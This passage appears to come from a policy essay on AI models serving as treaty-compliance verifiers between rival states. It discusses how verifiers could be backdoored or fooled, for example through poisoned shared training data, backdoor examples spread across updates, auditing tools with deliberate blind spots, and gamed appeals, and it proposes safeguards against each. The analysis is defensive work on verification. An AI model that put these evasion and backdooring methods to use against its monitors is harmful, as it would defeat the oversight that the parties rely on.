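A side that secretly knew how to attack the hash function could use a collision attack to produce two different files with the same hash. A host could then write an honest log and a false one together, hand over their shared hash, and decide later which log to show. A harder kind of attack finds a second file with the same hash as one that somebody else has fixed. A cheating side would need this harder attack to replace the weights of a jointly trained verifier, because the joint random numbers prevent either side from choosing the final file. Researchers have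 produced collisions for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, but no practical attack of the harder kind is publicly known for either.

The joint random draw has a different weakness. If one side could work backwards from a hash to the number behind it, it could wait for the other side's hash, recover the secret number and then choose its own number to produce any result it wanted. If signatures could be forged, a host could sign a false "compliant" verdict in the machine's name, or either side could fake the other's approval of a training run.

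If both sides hold a copy of the verifier's weights, they can check them without cryptography by comparing the files byte by byte. At 10 gigabits per second, a 60-gigabyte file takes about 48 seconds to read. The two sides would need a comparison device that both trust, but it could be very simple.

The host's records are harder to protect because the inspector may not see them. The parties could publish two hashes of each record, using functions with unrelated designs, so that a false record would have to match both. Two hashes would weaken the random draw, though, because the second gives an attacker another way to recover the secret number. Old records also need new hashes before the old functions fail. Otherwise, the inspector could not trust those records when a later model rereads them.

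The side with the weaker public models could still have the advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A Chinese agency that made a similar discovery would have good reasons to keep it secret.

### An older model, or one from the weaker side

The two sides could choose a verifier that is old or small enough for both to examine well. The examiners would then have better tools than its builder had. A smaller model may also be somewhat harder to poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 leading models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

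An old verifier falls further behind the frontier every day it stays in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier on December 3, 2026. If the parties froze it as their verifier that day, it would be 458 days behind after a year, and further behind any unreleased model that the host used to write its disguises. An older verifier is therefore better suited to narrow questions, where the treaty leaves little room for disguise, than to deciding what an unfamiliar body of code is for.

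The present gap makes it practical for the weaker side to build the verifier. The best open-weight model is Chinese and only about three months behind the best public US model. The United States could examine it with stronger tools, and China would reveal nothing new because the weights are already public. The nearest US equivalent, Amazon Ergo, is 177 days behind. Washington might still object to a Chinese verifier, given the strong suspicion in the House committee's report. Both countries would also inherit whatever is already in the starting weights.

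### Borrowed experts and borrowed tools

The weaker side could hire experts from a third country. Britain's part in testing Kimi K3 shows that governments other than the US and China can evaluate leading models, but Britain is a US ally and China is unlikely to see it as neutral. A neutral country may be even further behind in AI than the weaker side. Its experts would add independent judgement, but they might miss the same backdoor.

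For sensitive tests, Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust, which would keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The weaker side would benefit most if it could appoint some of the members and the panel could use the best available tools. Daley warns that the panel cannot create shared confidence if the parties distrust its members or how it handles their information.

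The stronger side could also lend its own inspection tools. But a dishonest lender could supply a tool that finds every backdoor except the lender's. The weaker side would have to examine the tool, and if it borrowed another tool to do so, it would face the same problem. It could end up in this position without noticing, because AI models now do much of the auditing. In several of the experiments on hidden behaviour described earlier, the auditor was a Claude model, so a Chinese team that copied the method exactly would be using an American model to look for American backdoors.

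The weaker side can test a borrowed tool by hiding its own backdoors in some models and counting how many the tool finds. This measures how well the tool detects backdoors in general, but a tool with one deliberate blind spot would still pass.

Trust in the tool matters much less when the tool finds a flaw in the verifier. If it produces a log that makes the verifier approve an obvious violation, the weaker side can run that log on its own copy of the verifier and see the result. It can't check a report that the verifier is clean in the same way. The weaker side should therefore accept every tool it can get, including its rival's, and use them to look for reasons to reject the verifier. Tools from several countries that distrust each other would help further, since a backdoor would go unnoticed only if all of them missed it.

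### Separate verifiers of unequal skill

If each side brings its own verifier on its own machine, the weaker side no longer has to find what the stronger side hid in a shared verifier. But suppose the stronger side's verifier would catch 90% of the weaker side's violations, while the weaker side's would catch only 60% of the stronger side's. Each inspector can fully trust only its own model, so the weaker side would get less protection from the same rule.

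More inspections could make up some of the difference. If the weaker side's verifier has a 60% chance of catching a violation in each inspection, three independent inspections would catch it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But the inspections would not be independent if the stronger host used one disguise that reliably fools the verifier. Each extra inspection would also release more information about the host, and the host might demand something in return.

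Disagreements would also be hard to settle. If the stronger side's model reports a violation and the weaker side's does not, the stronger side will say that its rival's model missed it, and the weaker side may suspect a pretext. The stronger side's model could point to the passages behind its verdict, and the weaker side, as host, could check them privately before anything left the room. This would help an honest host find an error or correct a misunderstanding, but a dishonest host could use the same explanation to disguise later violations better.

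The stronger side would also have to place its verifier in a rival's building, where theft of the model's weights would be a serious loss. It could use an older model instead of its best one. The older model would catch fewer violations, but the stronger side would lose less if the host broke into the machine.

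## Accepting the verifier, changing it and contesting its verdicts

No examination can prove a verifier clean, so at some point both governments have to decide whether to use it. If the treaty leaves that decision open, a host that wants to avoid inspection can keep objecting to a clean verifier. Under a two-way treaty the inspector has the same temptation, because neither side can use a verifier to inspect the other until both accept it.

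The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind in 1990. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, and American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk had installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look for banned ones in departing railcars. After American experts declared it ready, Soviet officials raised objections about tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety, and in March three railcars carrying missiles left without passing through the machine. Experts from both sides settled the objections in five days of talks, and the machine was working by the end of the month. The objections may have been sincere, but a sincere objection is hard to tell from a delaying tactic unless the parties have agreed beforehand what "ready" means.

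### Limits before tests

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, set numerical criteria for whether a radiation detector was ready to use. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors measured the background radiation twice, and the detector passed that step if the two readings differed by no more than 30% of their average. Otherwise, the inspectors took a third reading and compared it with whichever of the first two was closer to it. If that comparison also failed, the detector was unusable. When the inspecting side had supplied the detector, its sensitivity also had to be within 15% of the value measured in the laboratory.

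The limit on how many times the builder can repeat the test matters as much as the percentages. Suppose the parties agree to reject a verifier that raises more than 10 false alarms on 1,000 honest records. A good verifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would fail about 1.3% of the time, and a poor one with a rate of 2% would pass about 1% of the time. Allowing one repeat on fresh records would cut the good verifier's risk of rejection to about 0.02% and raise the poor one's chance of passing to about 2%. But if the builder could take the test 50 times, the poor verifier would pass about 40% of the time.

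The parties also need a limit for planted violations that the verifier clears, and they have to set both limits before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a host that saw six false alarms in 1,000 could say it would tolerate only five. Either side could also rig the test through its choice of records. For example, a host that wanted an excuse to refuse the verifier could submit the most suspicious-looking honest logs it could find. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on the labels for a large pool of records and then draw the test records from it at random.

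Once the limits are in place, both sides record the hash of the frozen model, run the tests and sign the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how the parties can load the model, the test program and the test data into a trusted execution environment, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. In a prototype, this cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. A treaty registry would probably hold only hashes of the test files, because a host could learn from the files themselves which disguises the inspector knows about.

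### The right to refuse

These limits cover ordinary errors, and a verifier with a backdoor could easily meet them. Each side therefore needs the right to refuse a verifier even if it meets the limits. Under New START, a side that wanted to use its own detectors had to give the other side one of each model to buy or examine. The other side had 30 days to say whether it would allow them, and the annex did not require it to give reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a state reject equipment on its approved list only if the item does not match the approved description or lacks the documents and devices that authenticate it.

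An AI treaty could use both rules in turn. For a fixed period, each side could refuse a new verifier without giving a reason. This would protect a host that has found a backdoor but cannot show the evidence without revealing a secret. After approval, a side could refuse the verifier only if the verifier's hash or the machine did not match the record.

A free right of refusal is dangerous if refusing means no inspection, so the treaty should name a fallback, such as the previous verifier or human inspectors with agreed access. The host would then have to weigh the verifier against an alternative it may like even less. New START created a similar incentive. The inspected side used the detectors to confirm its declaration that an object was non-nuclear, so a side that refused every detector gave up a way to prove its own claim. MacArthur and colleagues also expect reciprocity to restrain a host,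 since it will be the inspector on the next visit. This restraint is weaker if one side has much more to hide.

### Drawing one copy from many

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure for nuclear inspections in which the inspector randomly picks one of several copies for the measurement and takes at least one other home to dismantle. If the host has altered one of 20 copies and the inspector's laboratory dismantles the 19 that aren't used, the cheat works only if the inspector picks the altered copy for the measurement, which is a 1 in 20 chance. Otherwise, the altered copy ends up in the laboratory.

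The host's chance of getting away with tampering depends on how many copies the laboratory gets. If the inspector takes only one home, the host does best to alter ten of the 20. The chance that the copy in use is altered and the one in the laboratory is clean is then (10/20) × (10/19), or about 26%. If all 19 remaining copies go to the laboratory, altering more than one guarantees that the laboratory gets at least one altered copy.

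MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the draw does not authenticate anything by itself. It moves the examination to a place where the inspector has more time and freedom, but the inspector must still be able to find the alteration. Tolk (2007) notes in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that the testing often destroys the sample. The draw also has to come before the equipment measures anything secret. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter, and buying enough processors from one production lot to last the whole inspection programme.

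The people making the draw can be manipulated. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, in *Defining the Questions*, compare the host to a stage magician, who can swap an object during a distraction or steer a volunteer towards a particular card. An inspector in a hurry might pick the two devices with the longest power cords because they are easiest to set up. Hauck and colleagues suggest using dice and picking two copies together before deciding which one to use and which one to test.

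This method suits the machines that run a verifier, including the chips and the device that releases the verdict, because somebody could alter one machine and leave the rest alone. It adds nothing for 20 copies of one weights file, because copies with matching hashes are identical and examining 19 of them reveals no more than examining one.

A random draw could help with 20 models that one side has trained separately. The two sides would use one and examine the other 19 however they liked, for instance by retraining them or running real secrets through them. If the builder had planted a backdoor in just one model, that model would still have only a 1 in 20 chance of being used. But examiners are much worse at finding backdoors than at finding an extra chip. If a search finds a backdoor 20% of the time, the builder's chance of getting caught is 19%, compared with 95% if the search always found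 it. A builder could also put the same backdoor in all 20 models through the shared training data, and the draw would offer no protection beyond the search itself.

After the draw, the inspector must make sure that nobody changes the chosen machine. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* describes a method in which the inspector runs a secret series of random inputs through the equipment before the host handles it and repeats the series afterwards. In one simulated attack, the host knows that the inspection will be on a Friday between 2 and 3 pm. It removes 10% of a weapon's nuclear material and alters a software library so that, during that hour only, the detector counts 10% of the gamma rays twice. Hashing the analysis program would not reveal this, because the alteration is in the library. But the inspector's random inputs include different clock settings, and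 the method detected the tampering in the experiment.

Radiation counts vary by chance, so the inspector has to choose a threshold for a suspicious difference and accept some false alarms and misses. A verifier with exactly repeatable inference would not need a threshold, since every output should match bit for bit. But the inspector would still miss a change triggered only by something absent from the inspector's inputs.

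### Appealing against a false alarm

An honest host that receives a "violation" verdict needs a way to contest it without opening its files. The designers of the auditor-in-a-box prototype propose two kinds of appeal. The host can submit a small correction, such as fixing a typing error that triggered the verdict, or ask a question whose answer would clear up the misunderstanding. Suppose the verifier flags a job because its name suggests it continued an earlier training run. The host could ask whether the weights the job loaded have the same hash as those the earlier run saved. Both sides would have to approve the question, and the verifier would answer it in one word.

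If the host handed over the hashes of its records before the inspection, a correction cannot replace the original. The verifier would have to read both versions and independent evidence that the correction is true. Each answer on appeal also gives the inspector information, so it has to count towards the limit on the verifier's output.

Appeals help guilty hosts too. Suppose a verifier wrongly clears 10% of violations, and each appeal gives a guilty host another independent 10% chance of being cleared. One appeal raises its overall chance from 10% to 19%, and five raise it to 47%. A host that learned from each failure would have an even higher chance.

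To discourage this, the prototype's designers would keep a public log of every appeal, including the rejected ones. An honest host's log would show an occasional correction that worked the first time, while a host searching for a weakness would have repeated failures on record. This works best if the host has no copy of the verifier, because a host with a copy can test appeals privately, without the failures being logged, and then file only one that it knows will succeed.

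The designers also want a model to log a few words about each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." For a treaty, a short list of numbered reasons would be safer, because free text can hide a secret. Every alarm under a treaty also uses up part of the information limit and may damage relations between the two states. This leaves room for fewer extra alarms than the designers suggest when they argue that a good appeal process makes it safe to set the verifier to raise alarms more readily.

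If the host suspects the machine rather than the model, the two sides can run the same record again on a second machine. They should get exactly the same result, as Cankaya showed for ordinary inference software. A match rules out a fault or tampering that affected only the first machine. The verdict could still be wrong, because the same weights will repeat the same mistake, so the parties need another judge to check it. Similarly, when inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention send samples away for analysis, at least two laboratories must test them, and the inspected state may keep duplicates.

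Some disputes will remain unresolved after every appeal. Inspectors under the convention give the host their preliminary findings in writing, and the host countersigns only to show that it has seen them. The host can attach comments to the final report. If doubts remain, the head of the treaty organisation asks the state for clarification and, if that fails, informs the organisation's executive council. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing first for the usual causes of false alarms and agreeing on a series of increasingly revealing steps that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. The last step would probably be a human reading the disputed file, so a host that loses every appeal would have to choose between exposing a secret and leaving the accusation unanswered.

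### Suspecting a false clearance

Neither side will appeal against a false clearance, because the host has no reason to object and the inspector cannot tell from the verdict that it is wrong. The inspector therefore needs rights it can use even when the verifier has not raised an alarm.

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had to confirm that sealed canisters held SS-25 missiles, which the treaty allowed, rather than SS-20s, which it banned. An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming from each canister. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that if a reading differed from the agreed benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even if every canister passed, the inspectors could choose one at random and have it opened.

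A treaty could likewise let the inspector pick a few cleared records at random for a closer look by human experts or another model. This works less well for logs than for missiles. If one of ten canisters hides a missile, opening one at random has a 10% chance of exposing it. If five of 1,000 cleared records hide violations, the inspector would have to open 50 for about a 23% chance of finding at least one. The host would not accept many such openings, though even a small chance of being caught might deter a state with a lot to lose.

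A tip helps the inspector choose what to inspect. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedent. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff with the host's representatives present and record any refusal to answer in their report. Few employees would reveal a secret project in front of their own government, so private channels matter more than interviews of this kind.

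The inspector could then demand the records of a particular week. The host could not easily invent these records afterwards if devices had already hashed the data centre's traffic, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Having to justify each demand might expose the inspector's informant. A treaty could allow the inspector a few unexplained demands a year, each also covering some randomly chosen weeks, so that the host could not tell which week had prompted the demand.

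If the inspector confirms a violation that the verifier cleared, both sides should stop using that model until they know why it missed the violation. The cause could be an honest error, a disguised violation or a backdoor in the model. They would also have to reread every other record the model had cleared, because it may have missed other violations for the same reason.

### New versions

The two sides have to update the verifier even after both have accepted it, because the host's methods and disguises keep improving. But every new version needs fresh tests, and each side has to ask again whether the other has hidden something.

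Past treaties offer some guidance on who must agree to a change. Under New START, a side could add a new type of inspection aircraft by giving notice. The change took effect after three months, and any disagreement went to a joint commission. Radiation detectors needed express permission. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* replaced the definition of a detector in START I, an earlier treaty, by formal agreement between the parties. A new verifier is closer to a detector than to an aircraft, so a side's silence should not count as consent.

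| Approach | What the two sides must redo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, with no changes until it ends | Nothing during the term | The host has longer to learn how to fool the model |
| Small changes, each retested | The fine-tuning and the acceptance tests | Small changes can add up to a large one |
| Full repetition | Every step, starting with the choice of model | It is slow, and either side may refuse the result |

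Small changes are quick to make, since both sides can repeat the fine-tuning in minutes and compare the new weights with the old ones. But comparing each version only with the previous one lets small losses add up. If each version may miss half a percentage point more violations than the one before, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 85% without breaking any limit. A cheating party might also spread the training examples for a backdoor over several updates. The parties should therefore test every version against the original limits and compare its weights with those of both the first version and the previous one.

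Full repetition lets the two sides start from a stronger model. It is also the only one of the three options that can remove a backdoor in the original starting weights, although the new starting weights may contain another. Training a large verifier from scratch could take 78 days, and both sides would then still have to examine it.

A combination is probably best. The parties could approve a verifier for about a year, allow small changes during that time only to repair faults that both have reproduced, and start work on a full replacement well before the term ends. They would also have to decide what happens if they have not agreed on a replacement by then. A host that refused every successor could escape inspection if the old verifier expired, or keep a model it had learned to fool if the old verifier stayed in use indefinitely. The treaty could instead keep the old verifier in use and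 increase the number of cleared records that the inspector may open each month until both sides accept a new one.
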